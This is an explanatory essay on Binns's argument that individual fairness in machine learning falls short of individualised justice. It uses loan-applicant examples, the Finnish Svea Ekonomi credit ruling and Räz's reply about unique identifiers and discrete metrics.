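# Binns on individualised justice, and whether individual fairness is compatible with it

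## What is individual fairness?

Individual fairness is a standard that requires automated systems to make similar predictions or decisions about people who are similar with respect to a task, such as repaying a loan. The idea is part of research on fairness in machine learning, where programs find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues defined it mathematically in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), and most later work starts from their definition.

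The term "individual fairness" suggests an older ideal from law and ethics, individualised justice, which holds that each person deserves to be assessed on their own case rather than by a guess based on other people. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, objected that an individually fair model still generalises between people who share the same features. Whether the objection works depends heavily on exactly how individual fairness is defined.

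### Features, predictors and groups

Suppose a lender records each applicant's yearly income and number of missed payments. Each of these is a feature. The feature space is the set of all combinations the lender could record, so an income of 30,000 with two missed payments is one point in it. A predictor is a function that takes such a point and returns a score, a decision or a probability of a decision. This lender's predictor returns a probability of approval, which only the two features can affect.

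Group fairness is any requirement that a statistic, such as the acceptance rate or an error rate, be equal across groups. The simplest version is statistical parity, which requires equal acceptance rates. If a lender approves 60 of 200 men, it has to approve 30 of 100 women, since both rates are 30%. Dwork and colleagues allow the two rates to differ by some small amount ε. One attraction of parity is that, when it holds exactly, knowing that somebody got a loan gives no clue to which group they belong to.

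But a lender can satisfy parity and still treat individuals badly. Suppose 40 of the 100 women would repay, and the lender approves 30 of the other 60. The approval rates match, but the 40 creditworthy women get no loans. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a firm might deliberately choose unqualified members of a group to justify rejecting the group later. They mention a milder variant that apparently occurs in hiring, where firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones.

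This can also happen without bad faith. In another of their examples, talented students from one culture go into engineering, while those from another go into finance. A recruiter who knows only the second culture looks for economics graduates everywhere, and so picks the wrong people from the first, even though the selection rates satisfy parity. Parity for a group also does not guarantee parity for subsets within it. An advertiser can show an advert to the members of one group most likely to want the product and the members of another least likely to want it. Both groups see the advert at the same rate, but nearly all the customers come from the first.

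In all of these cases, a particular person complains and can point to somebody no better qualified who did better. Dwork and colleagues wanted a definition that captures this complaint.

### The definition

Write M for the predictor, and p and q for any two applicants. M is individually fair if, for every pair p and q,

D(M(p), M(q)) ≤ d(p, q).

The similarity metric, d, gives the distance between two people for the task at hand, from 0 for people who count as alike to 1 for people who are as different as possible. D is the distance between the treatments they get. For a loan that the lender either grants or refuses, D can be the gap between their probabilities of approval. The inequality means that the gap in treatment can't be larger than the gap between the people. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.

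Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara apply for a loan. Ana and Ben have identical records, so d = 0 and they must get the same approval probability, say 0.60. Cara's income is a little higher, which puts Cara at distance 0.1 from Ana. If the lender gives Cara 0.68, the pair passes because the gap in treatment is 0.08, which is less than 0.1, but at 0.80 the gap is 0.20 and the pair fails.

The choice of D can change whether the lender's decisions pass. Dwork and colleagues also consider a version based on ratios, which takes the logarithm of the largest factor by which the two people's chances of any outcome differ. Ana's chance of refusal is 0.40 and Cara's is 0.32, a factor of 1.25, whose logarithm is about 0.22. On that version, even approval chances of 0.60 and 0.68 would fail. The plain gap is easier to follow, and it's enough for the lender example.

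The condition also permits very different sets of probabilities. Ana and Cara could get 0.20 and 0.28, or 0.60 and 0.68. They could even get 0.60 and 0.52, although Cara has the better record. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, point out that the definition has no direction, because when two similar people get different treatment, it doesn't determine which of them the decision-maker wronged. They also credit it with a practical advantage, since two people are always enough to prove a violation. Proving a breach of statistical parity requires statistics on whole groups.

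A lender that refuses everybody satisfies the condition, so Dwork and colleagues treat individual fairness as a constraint rather than a goal. The lender assigns a loss to each kind of mistake, then looks for the predictor with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the inequality. Two advertisers can accept the same metric and each build a fair predictor for its own purpose, even if one wants to reach people with good credit and the other people with poor credit.

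### Different people at distance zero

In ordinary mathematics, a metric gives distance zero only between a thing and itself. Dwork and colleagues drop that requirement in a footnote. They require only that their d is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero between a person and themselves. Räz (2023) notes in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, which also contains a reply to Binns, that the strict term is "pseudo-metric".

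Ana and Ben are at distance zero because their records are identical, but d can also be zero for people with different records. The lender might treat incomes of 30,000 and 30,010 as the same. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young obese person and an old fit person, who may be alike when the task is to predict a stroke. A metric can also leave out a feature for moral reasons, so that two defendants who differ only in race are at distance zero. At the other extreme, the discrete metric puts any two different records at distance one.

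Dwork and colleagues define d on people, while Räz defines it on people's features. The difference usually doesn't matter, but it could for Ana and Ben. Someone who knows them both might say they differ in a way that is relevant to repayment but that the lender never recorded, so d between the two people should be above zero. The predictor would still give them the same probability, because it has only their records. In the figures for Ana, Ben and Cara, d is the distance between records, following Räz.

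### Why the predictor returns probabilities

Suppose the lender drops the probabilities and approves everyone above a certain income. Two applicants just on either side of the cut-off are at a distance of almost zero, but their treatment differs by the full 1, so the condition fails. Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because the same thing happens at the new one. Without probabilities, the lender can meet the condition only by approving everybody or refusing everybody.

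Ben-David and colleagues give the general result that the only yes/no rules satisfying the condition on a connected feature space (roughly, one without gaps) are constant ones. This assumes that the distance between two records shrinks towards zero as their feature values get closer. A feature like missed payments has gaps because it is counted in whole numbers, so a non-constant yes/no rule could satisfy the condition. But it would do so only if applicants on either side of the cutoff were at distance 1, which would give a lot of weight to one missed payment.

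The same problem arises when a lender computes fair probabilities and then applies a cut-off to them, which Räz warns can break the condition. With a cut-off of 0.65, Cara gets the loan and Ana doesn't, so their treatment differs by 1 even though they are only 0.1 apart.

So M returns a probability, and in principle the lender draws lots. If the lender draws separately for Ana and Ben, each with a 0.60 chance, then 48% of the time one of them gets the loan and the other doesn't. This still satisfies individual fairness, because it equalises their chances rather than their outcomes. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, add that the same person may get different answers if they apply twice, which hardly looks fair.

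Wu and colleagues study how to return to a fixed yes/no rule without losing too much. The simplest method is to draw one cut-off at random between 0 and 1 and use it for everyone. Ana and Ben then always get the same answer, and Ana and Cara get different answers only if the cut-off falls between 0.60 and 0.68, which happens 8% of the time. Averaged over the draw, the condition holds. However, total approvals can vary widely, since a cut-off of 0.95 may exclude nearly everyone. The earlier result also still applies, because the lender ends up with an ordinary cut-off. Wu and colleagues also prove that drawing from any finite collection of yes/no rules always leaves some violation of the condition on a convex feature space (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), unless every rule in the collection is constant.

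### Where the metric comes from

The discussion so far has taken the metric d as given, as Dwork and colleagues did, though they call justifying it one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Ideally, they say, d would capture the truth about who is similar to whom. Otherwise, it should be society's best current approximation, public and open to revision. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. They note that institutions already use rough metrics, such as credit scores for loans and combinations of grades and test scores for college places. Ben-David and colleagues are more critical, writing that the definition "outsources" what is fair to whoever supplies d.

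Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposed learning the similarity metric from a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows enough to judge similarity for the task. Few people can say consistently that Ana is 0.1 from Cara, but it is much easier to say whether Ana is more like Ben or Cara. Ilvento showed that an arbiter can rank all the applicants by their distance from one reference person using only these comparisons, and that a much smaller number of numerical answers can then convert the ranking into approximate distances. A metric that understates distances doesn't harm fairness, because it only makes the condition stricter. The main results assume a single arbiter, or several who never disagree.

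Others learn the metric from data. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020), start from groups of similar cases or from pairs labelled similar or dissimilar, so someone still has to judge which cases are similar.

As of 2026 the problem is still open. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, write that the missing metric has prevented widespread adoption of individual fairness. Their own method uses only questions of the "more like Ben or more like Cara?" kind and tolerates wrong answers. They tested it on artificial data and on real records about employment, credit-card default and diabetes. A predictor trained to be fair under the recovered metric was almost as fair under the "true" one, with a difference below 1% on their fairness measure.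 But they had generated the "true" metric at random and simulated the answers. So the test shows that the method can recover a metric of the assumed mathematical form if experts have one in mind, but not whether they do.

A study by Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, gives some reason to doubt that similarity functions match people's sense of similarity. It showed 234 people pairs of real defendants from Maryland. A similarity function had rated each pair as highly similar, yet a model had labelled one defendant low-risk and the other high-risk. If the function matched respondents' sense of similarity, most should have called this unfair. But when they saw only criminal history, 54% of the ratings were "fair". Adding race, sex or age made no statistically significant difference. Nguyen and colleagues chose the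 features largely on legal and policy grounds, and concluded that the similarity metric should count age and sex and ignore race.

Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, used data from COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Ten annotators per group of defendants judged which pairs were similar. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.55 for one group and 0.51 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Sixty other people then judged how large a gap in risk scores was acceptable between similar defendants. The typical threshold was about 0.04 among Black respondents and 0.06 among white respondents, though Shah does not take this as proof that the two communities differ. Ana and Cara's gap of 0.08 would have been too wide for the typical respondent in either panel, though comparing loans with criminal risk may be of limited value.

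In the meantime, many researchers use a default distance. According to *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026), choosing a distance generally requires deep knowledge of the domain. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, also stress that the principle can't be applied until someone specifies who is comparable with whom. In their experiments, they rescale the features to a common spread and take the straight-line distance between the points. For the lender, that would make a typical difference in income count as much as a typical difference in missed payments, even though no one has argued that it should.

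## What is individualised justice, and why does Binns say individual fairness fails it?

Individualised justice is the ideal of assessing each person on their own case. Unlike individual fairness, it has no agreed formula, but the example of Ana and Ben, the two loan applicants with identical records, illustrates the basic idea.

Suppose both records show two missed payments. Ana missed hers because she was in hospital, and Ben just neglected his. The lender records how many payments each person missed but not why, so an individually fair predictor must give them the same approval probability, which was 0.60 in the earlier example. On the individualised view, the lender should find out what happened to Ana before deciding.

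### Aristotle's two maxims

Binns connects individual fairness and individualised justice with two different remarks by Aristotle. The better-known one is that we should treat like cases alike, and Dwork and colleagues appealed to much the same thought when they introduced individual fairness. The other is that human behaviour is among the things about which "it is not possible to pronounce rightly in general terms". Binns takes this to mean that people deserve to be assessed individually, rather than under rules drawn from earlier, similar cases. He credits the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer with the names "individualised" and "particularised" justice.

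In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, Schauer considers the like-cases maxim almost completely empty. Any two things share some properties and differ in others, so nobody can apply the maxim until they have decided which properties count. Ana and Ben are alike if only the number of missed payments counts, but unlike if the reason for missing them counts too. Individual fairness uses the similarity metric to decide which properties count, so it matters a great deal where the metric comes from.

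Schauer's main subject is precedent, the practice of following earlier court decisions even when the judge thinks they were mistaken. Two cases are rarely identical, so Schauer argues that precedent means treating somewhat different cases as if they were the same, and sometimes ignoring differences that matter. He therefore disagrees with the common justification for precedent, that like cases deserve like treatment. His example is the US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart, who dissented from a 1965 ruling on contraception but relied on it in 1973 when the court ruled on abortion, although the two obviously differ. Schauer thinks stability and predictability can be good reasons to follow precedent anyway. Pass/fail grading similarly gives the same grade to an excellent student and one who barely passed.

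In *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*, Johnson and Jordan (2025) disagree that the maxim is empty. They turn it into a formal condition and derive other well-known principles from it, including Aristotle's idea that treatment should be proportional. Their worry is nearly the opposite of Schauer's, because they find that the maxim settles far more cases than we would want.

The two maxims come into conflict when somebody fixes the criterion of likeness in advance. Without a fixed criterion, if Ana's hospital stay matters, then she and Ben aren't alike, and the like-cases maxim doesn't require the lender to treat them the same. Once the lender has announced that only income and missed payments count, the like-cases maxim favours giving Ana and Ben the same answer, while individualised justice favours looking for whatever the criterion left out. If a loan officer makes an exception for Ana,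 another applicant who was also in hospital but met a less sympathetic officer can complain of inconsistency.

The two ideas also differ in how many people they involve. The like-cases maxim and Dwork and colleagues' inequality are both about pairs of people. A lender that refuses everybody treats everyone the same and so satisfies individual fairness, but Ana could still complain, without comparing herself to Ben, that nobody considered her case.

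### The ideal in law and philosophy

German lawyers call this ideal *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, which Binns translates as "justice in the particular case". He cites a 2008 book by the legal scholar Gabriele Britz on the constitutional limits of statistical discrimination, which means judging people by what is statistically true of a group they belong to. The book's title contrasts *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit* with generalisation.

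Binns finds a similar idea in *Rice v. Cayetano*, a US Supreme Court case decided in 2000. He quotes a line from it about respect for "the unique personality each of us possesses", and reads it as an objection to deciding about one person by generalising about similar people. But the case was about a Hawaiian election in which only people of a certain ancestry could vote, so it more directly supports a narrower principle, that states shouldn't sort people by ancestry. Someone could accept this principle without objecting to a lender that sorts people by missed payments.

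Binns's earlier paper *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) discusses how far the ideal of individualised justice extends. In one example, an employer reads that smokers are less hard-working on average, and so rejects a smoker in favour of a less qualified non-smoker. Even if the statistic is true, the smoker seems to suffer for how other smokers behave. Some philosophers think this is what makes discrimination wrong in general, whether the group is smokers or travellers from Muslim-majority countries. Binns points out that if they're right, algorithmic decisions face a serious problem, because they give any two people with the same attributes the same output by design. But he also reports the objection that this account covers too much, since turning away smokers doesn't strike most people as discrimination in the way that turning away members of a religion does. Schauer goes further and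 holds that all judgement involves generalising, even when it appears to be about an individual.

### A credit refusal in Finland

In July 2015 a man in his thirties from rural Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. He had no payment defaults on file, and the company never asked about his income. Instead it relied on a score that depended on his age, gender, first language and place of residence. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* gives the fullest account of the case.

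The scoring system calculated how common bad credit records were in various groups and gave fewer points to groups where they were more common. Men default more often than women, so men got fewer points, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. The applicant would have got the credit if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish. When he asked for an explanation, the company accepted that such a score might differ significantly from the applicant's own profile, and that this could seem unfair.

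Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the company in decision 216/2017. The European Data Protection Board's notice *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) dates the ruling to 21 March 2018. The tribunal banned the practice and threatened a fine of 100,000 euros if it continued. The company said it would appeal, but never did.

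Part of the tribunal's reasoning is very close to individualised justice. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, quote its view that assessing creditworthiness means assessing the applicant's own "credit behaviour, credit history, income level and assets", which a lender can't replace with a statistical model of "the behaviour and characteristics of others". The tribunal also rejected using place of residence, because the company had no evidence that general data about an area showed anything about whether a particular resident could repay.

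However, the tribunal had a second reason that has little to do with individual assessment. Age, gender and language are protected characteristics under Finnish equality law. According to Finland's financial regulator (FIN-FSA, 2020), the tribunal found that lenders may never use gender as a factor in a credit decision, and that using native language was particularly reprehensible. It was more tolerant of lenders using age, mainly for young applicants. A lender that examined every applicant's finances in detail, but then deducted a few points from men, would still break the law.

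The ruling also stops short of the ideal Binns describes. The tribunal objected to an assessment based *solely* on a model of other people. FIN-FSA says lenders may generally use statistical methods to complement an assessment of the customer's finances, including methods that compare the customer with a "statistically comparable reference group". Sargeant and Magnusson conclude from the ruling that the company needed better inputs, such as income, debts and employment. But a model with those inputs would still learn from other borrowers what a given income or debt implies about repayment.

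Individual fairness would have helped the man only in part. If the similarity metric ignores gender, a woman of the same age and first language from the same area is at distance zero from him, and since she would have got the credit, the company fails the test. But if the company drops gender, language and residence and scores people on age alone, a suitable score passes under a metric based on age, because people of the same age are treated the same and people of similar ages similarly. The company can therefore pass the test while still knowing nothing about the man's finances.

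The same issue arises in insurance. In a report to parliament, Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman (2018) described insurers who refused people with Asperger's syndrome on the grounds that the diagnosis made depression or accidents more likely. The ombudsman held that insurers should evaluate each person individually and not refuse them just because of a diagnosis.

FIN-FSA's *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers’ creditworthiness* (2026) says that a payment default on the register doesn't automatically rule out a new loan, and that the lender must assess the number and background of any defaults. A registered default is presumably more serious than a late instalment, but the same principle would require a lender to consider Ana's hospital stay. But most of the lenders reviewed refuse anyone with a default, and FIN-FSA couldn't confirm that all of them look into the circumstances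 properly.

### The rest of Binns's paper

Binns's 2020 paper is mostly about the widespread belief that individual fairness and group fairness conflict. He starts with an employer whose hiring model favours men. The employer adjusts the model, and a man who doesn't get an interview points to women with very similar qualifications who did. Many researchers see a trade-off between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals, and propose ways to balance them. Binns argues that the two do not conflict in principle.

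The principles he considers are consistency and egalitarianism. Consistency, the like-cases maxim again, seems to belong with individual fairness, but it doesn't settle which features to compare when deciding whether the rejected man and the successful women are similar. Egalitarianism is the view that people should be equal in some important respect. One version, luck egalitarianism, holds that nobody should be worse off because of circumstances they didn't choose. It can shape a similarity metric just as easily as it can support group fairness, where it seems to belong because nobody chooses their race or gender. For example, if two applicants have the same exam score but one sat the exam in a second language, the metric can count that one as better qualified.

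Binns's main example is a college choosing between applicants from two groups, A and B, where group A has lower scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. Suppose the college concludes that adversity lowers group A's scores by an average of 100 points. It could then adjust its similarity metric so that a 1500 from group A counts as similar to a 1600 from group B. It could also use a group measure, statistical parity, and admit the same proportion of each group.

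Now suppose the college thinks the gap comes from personal choices, such as how hard people study. It can compare raw scores, so that 1500 is just 1500. Or it can use a group measure called equal calibration, which requires the model's probabilities to be equally accurate for both groups. If the model gives some applicants a 70% chance of graduating, then about 70% of them should graduate, whichever group they are from. This allows very different admission rates, as long as graduation rates differ too. Binns sets out the options like this:

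| Assumed cause of the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Raw similarity metric | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Similarity metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

Binns concludes that the real disagreement is between people who think the gap reflects injustice and people who think it reflects choice, not between individual and group measures. Each side can express its view with either kind of measure. Two group measures can also conflict with each other. In the dispute over COMPAS, the American risk-scoring tool, researchers showed that equal calibration and equal false positive rates couldn't both hold.

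His second example is a bank whose records show that women repay less often than men. The bank investigates and finds that its clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines, and that women were more likely to be single parents with unpredictable expenses. A "late" payment on a woman's record may be one that a clerk would have overlooked for a man. If the bank decides that these differences are unjust, it can adjust the records of individual women or use a group measure. Either way, a man may complain that he lost out to a less qualified woman, so individual fairness loses its appeal as a way to avoid that complaint.

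I find the general point convincing, but the two measures in each row aren't equivalent.

Suppose group A's average score is 150 points lower than group B's, and adversity explains only 100 of them. After the adjustment, a 50-point gap remains, so the college may admit a larger share of group B, which would violate parity. The two measures agree only when injustice explains the whole gap. Binns partly allows for this, since he presents his two cases as the ends of a spectrum.

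The 100 points are also an average. An applicant from group A whose parents paid for a private tutor gets the same adjustment as one who worked nights through school. So this individual measure still generalises about a group.

### The argument against individual fairness

Someone could accept everything so far and still prefer individual fairness, on the grounds that it treats people as individuals and not as members of groups. Binns's argument about individualised justice is a reply to this person. It runs roughly as follows:

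1. Individualised justice requires decision-makers to assess each case on its own, without relying on what they inferred from similar cases in the past. They may also need to bring in new kinds of information and reasoning.
2. A trained model treats a person as a set of features, and everyone with the same features gets the same outcome.
3. The model gives them that outcome because they are like earlier people who had those features.
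4. Making the model individually fair doesn't change either of these facts.
5. Therefore, an individually fair model doesn't deliver individualised justice.

The fourth premise is true of Dwork and colleagues' definition. Their inequality can hold whether or not the predictor learned from other people's histories. Binns concludes that individual fairness is itself akin to group generalisation with very small groups.

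Binns argues that if generalising about people is wrong when the group is women or smokers, it should also be wrong when the group is people with an income of 30,000 and two missed payments. This argument doesn't depend on individualised justice being a good ideal, and Binns calls that ideal "deeply impractical" for anyone who wants to replace human decisions with algorithms. A defender of individual fairness could reasonably reply that only some generalisations are wrong, such as those based on race or gender, but this gives up the claim that individual fairness is better because it avoids generalising.

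### Three complaints Ana could make

The argument combines three different complaints about trained models, and a lender could fix one of them without fixing the others.

The simplest objection is that people with the same features get the same outcome even when they differ in a way that matters. Ana and Ben both get 0.60, although she was in hospital and he wasn't. If Ben had also been in hospital, and their cases were alike in every other way that mattered, few people would object to the same answer for both. The lender could deal with this particular case by recording hospital stays. Räz's reply to Binns considers the extreme version of this fix, in which the features are rich enough to tell any two people apart.

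Another complaint is that the outcome depends on what earlier borrowers did. Suppose the lender has lent to 100 people with exactly Ana and Ben's record, and 60 of them repaid, which is where the 0.60 comes from. Twenty of the 100 had missed their payments because they were in hospital, and 18 of those 20 repaid. Of the other 80, 42 repaid, or about 53%. Ana's chance of approval is therefore lower than it would be if the lender separated the two groups, and Ben's is a little higher.

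If the lender starts recording hospital stays, Ana's probability of repaying rises to 0.90 and Ben's falls to about 0.53. They no longer get the same outcome, so the complaint about sameness no longer applies. But Ana's 0.90 still comes from the repayment records of 20 strangers. Her hospital stay helps her only because 18 of them repaid, and if most had defaulted, it would have counted against her. More detail makes the generalisation narrower and probably more accurate, but the lender is still judging Ana by what other people did.

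The remaining complaint is that the lender fixes the inputs in advance. Ana may have a letter from the hospital, but the application form has nowhere to put it. Adding a box for hospital stays would help her, but not an applicant whose employer paid wages late or one whose bank made a mistake. A system that could read letters would be much less restricted, though it might still rely on what happened to earlier borrowers.

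Binns mentions new kinds of reasoning as well as new information, and the reasoning may be harder to supply. Suppose Ana's illness is likely to return. A model that estimates repayment should lower her probability, but a loan officer might think the illness excuses her missed payments. Even with the same facts, the officer would be deciding whether it is fair to hold those payments against her, while the model would be estimating whether she will repay. Ben has no excuse to offer, so the fixed inputs may make no difference to him, or may even help him by keeping the lender from asking.

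These complaints don't always apply together. If a lender refuses everyone with more than one missed payment, and chose that limit without looking at any data, then Ana and Ben get the same outcome from fixed inputs, but the lender hasn't inferred anything from earlier borrowers. Such a rule can be just as insensitive to Ana's situation as a trained model. Binns's argument is about models that learn from past cases, so only part of it applies to this rule.

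### How far the argument reaches

Dwork and colleagues' definition does not mention training, and their distance is between people, not records. In principle, a panel of loan officers could satisfy individual fairness by interviewing Ana and Ben at length, taking account of the hospital stay, deciding that the two are far apart, and giving them different chances. Binns accordingly limits his conclusion to individual fairness in so far as it is "viable" as a measure for machine learning. A practical measure needs a list of features and a metric that works on new applicants, and his objections apply to these requirements.

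Even a perfect metric wouldn't guarantee that Ana gets individual treatment, because the inequality only limits how much her outcome can differ from Ben's. If Ana and Ben are at distance 0.3, the lender may still give both of them 0.60.

Binns's conclusion could mean that individual fairness doesn't guarantee individualised justice, which is clearly right, or that the two are incompatible, so that no individually fair model could be individually just. Binns's wording sometimes suggests the stronger claim, as in the abstract's claim that individual justice "contradicts" individual fairness. The complaint about sameness doesn't establish incompatibility, since the lender can add features. The complaint about inference supports it better, but only if individualised justice forbids all reliance on earlier cases.

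Some people adopt individual fairness because they want to treat others as individuals. If machine learning is incompatible with that aim, Binns writes at the end of the paper, perhaps they should reconsider whether to use it in such contexts at all. He also mentions the less drastic option of keeping a person available to consider information that the model leaves out, and he returned to this option in a 2022 article. For Ana, that person would be a loan officer who reads the letter from the hospital and has the authority to change the decision.

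## Does a rich enough set of features make individual fairness individualised?

Ana and Ben get the same answer because the lender records only two things about them. If it recorded enough, it could tell any two people apart. Räz argues that individual fairness then turns into a kind of individualised justice, which would mean Binns was wrong to call the two incompatible.

Räz's reply is one paragraph in a paper about a different problem, gerrymandering. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2022, and the final version appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2024. Gerrymandering originally meant drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Räz uses the term to mean changing a predictor so that it still passes one fairness test but does worse on another.

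Suppose a lender whose scores satisfy individual fairness wants to rank an applicant with 0.60 below one with 0.50. It can reverse the order of scores between 0.50 and 0.60 by lowering 0.60 to 0.40 and 0.55 to 0.45, while leaving 0.50 unchanged. It then subtracts 0.20 from every score above 0.60. No two scores are further apart than before, so the new scores still satisfy individual fairness, even though the better applicant now ranks lower. If one group is overrepresented throughout the reversed range, and has the same share of its members above that range as other groups do, its average score falls further than theirs. Räz adds that this method only works with lopsided distributions like this one, and that a check for statistical parity would detect some cases.

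The reply to Binns is in the second half of the paper, which changes the features and the similarity metric but keeps the same predictor.

### The result

A feature space has unique identifiers if no two people share a point in it. Räz suggests that a record could include a person's complete DNA sequence, a picture of their face or their fingerprints. He combines such a space with the discrete metric, which puts any two different points at distance 1. He also assumes that D, the distance between two people's treatments, never exceeds 1, which is true of the gap between two approval probabilities.

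Under these assumptions, every predictor satisfies individual fairness. This is Proposition 29 in the published paper, and the proof is short:

1. Take any two different people. They don't share a point, so their points p and q are different.
2. The discrete metric therefore gives d(p, q) = 1.
3. D(M(p), M(q)) is at most 1 whatever the predictor M does, so D(M(p), M(q)) ≤ d(p, q).

So the lender could approve Ana for certain and refuse Ben for certain, or the reverse, or pick everyone's probability out of a hat.

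The assumption about D is necessary. Dwork and colleagues also considered a version of D based on ratios, which has no upper limit. Under that version, if any two people are at distance one, their chances of any outcome can differ by a factor of at most about 2.72. If Ana's approval probability is 0.60, Ben's must lie between about 0.22 and 0.85. This still constrains the lender, though loosely. Larger distances would loosen the constraint further, but no finite distance would let the lender approve one of them for certain and refuse the other for certain.

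The unique identifiers aren't needed for the result. If the lender that records only income and missed payments uses the discrete metric, two applicants with different records are at distance one, so the lender can treat them however it likes. Two applicants with the same record get the same probability from any predictor, because a predictor is a function of the record. Every predictor therefore passes here too, even though Ana and Ben still share a point. Räz doesn't remark on this, but it means that his two assumptions have separate effects. The discrete metric removes the constraint, and the unique identifiers allow a predictor to treat Ana and Ben differently.

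### The opposite extremes

Räz also considers the metric that is always zero. Everyone then counts as alike, so the lender has to give everyone the same probability, as long as D is zero only for identical treatments.

A feature space with a single point also makes every predictor constant, whatever the metric, because the lender has no information that distinguishes one applicant from another. With the zero metric, by contrast, the lender may know a great deal about Ana and Ben but cannot act on that knowledge without violating the fairness condition.

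In the preprint, Räz adds a space with two points. If the lender records only whether an applicant has ever missed a payment, there are two groups, which the lender can treat alike or differently. These examples suggest a scale that runs from everybody looking the same, through groups, to everybody being unique. Fairness may seem to become more individualised along this scale.

### Does this contradict Binns?

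Räz argues that a rich enough set of features does make individual fairness individualised. With unique identifiers and the discrete metric, he writes, everyone has something that distinguishes them from everyone else, and a decision-maker can use it to justify treating them differently. He says the resulting notion of fairness doesn't allow statistical generalisation and requires individualised decisions, because "there are no restrictions on the predictor function". He therefore thinks Binns is wrong to claim that individual fairness is incompatible with individualised justice.

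But Räz also says that the same combination makes individual fairness "almost empty", because it is compatible with any predictor. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because a condition that permits every predictor can't require individualised ones.

In each of the following examples, which Räz doesn't discuss, the lender has everyone's fingerprints on file and uses the discrete metric.

Suppose first that loan officers interview every applicant at length, read any letters they bring, and decide each case on its own. The lender stores the decisions under the applicants' fingerprints, and the predictor looks them up. A lender using this predictor satisfies both individual fairness and individualised justice. If Binns meant that no individually fair procedure could be individually just, Räz has refuted him.

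Now suppose the lender gives every applicant 0.60 without reading any applications. This satisfies individual fairness because, as Dwork and colleagues noted, a constant predictor does so under any metric.

Finally, suppose the lender gives each applicant, as their score, the average repayment rate of earlier borrowers in their postcode. This is a very crude statistical generalisation, and the fingerprints have no effect on it, but it also passes. Svea Ekonomi's score, which the Finnish tribunal banned, would pass too if it were rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

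The examples support the claim that individual fairness is compatible with individualised justice, but not the claim that it becomes "a kind of individualized justice". Compatibility is also a weak claim here, because by the same argument individual fairness is compatible with judging people by their postcode.

Proposition 29 may also not have been needed to establish compatibility. Dwork and colleagues define distance between people, not records, so everybody is already a separate point, as in Räz's rich feature space. They remark that extending a predictor from a sample of people to everyone is a further challenge. Binns was writing about individual fairness as a practical measure for machine learning, where that challenge can't be avoided because a table of past decisions has no entry for the next applicant.

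Of the three complaints Ana could make, Räz's reply answers the one about sameness, since she and Ben no longer have to get the same outcome. As the postcode example illustrates, it doesn't answer the complaint that her outcome depends on what earlier borrowers did. It doesn't help much with the complaint about fixed inputs either. A file that includes a DNA sequence is much longer than the old form, but the lender still decided in advance what goes into it, and it may still have no place for a letter from the hospital.

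Räz and Binns may disagree partly because they use "individualised justice" differently. In the preprint, Räz describes it as "predictions that depend on the features of individuals". The lender's original predictor already fits that description, since it depends on Ana's income and missed payments. Binns's ideal is more demanding, because it also requires the lender to set aside what it inferred from earlier cases. Räz's conclusion is easy to accept under his own description, but it then doesn't address Binns's ideal.

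### Could a stricter condition require individual treatment?

One might try to repair the argument by strengthening individual fairness. Räz himself complains that the inequality stops differences in treatment from being too large but never stops them from being too small. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, defines the missing half, which he calls the inverse Lipschitz condition:

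D(M(p), M(q)) ≥ d(p, q).

This requires the lender to treat different people differently. If the distance between Ana and Ben is 0.3, the lender can no longer give them both 0.60. Eva thinks this requirement is at least as well motivated as the original, but he rejects both as tests of fairness because he sees no good way to choose the metric.

The inverse condition would rule out constant predictors for any lender whose applicants aren't all alike. But under Räz's discrete metric, no predictor could satisfy it for three or more applicants, because any two of them would need approval probabilities that differ by 1. If Ana's were 1 and Ben's were 0, Cara's couldn't differ from both by 1.

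The lender could avoid this by changing D so that any difference in treatment, however small, counts as 1. The condition would then require only that no two people get exactly the same probability. But the lender could meet it without looking at anyone's case, by taking the postcode averages and adding a different tiny amount for each fingerprint.

### Fingerprints and hospital stays

The fingerprint trick works because Räz's definition of unique identifiers requires only that two records differ, not that the difference matters. A fingerprint distinguishes Ana from Ben but gives the lender no reason to prefer either of them. A recorded hospital stay might, because it may change what the lender can infer about Ana from her missed payments, or whether it is fair to hold them against her.

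A hospital stay also identifies people poorly, since many applicants will have had one. Features that justify a decision are often shared by many people in this way, and the features that best single people out may be useless for justifying one. Räz seems to overlook this when he writes that distinguishing features can justify different treatment.

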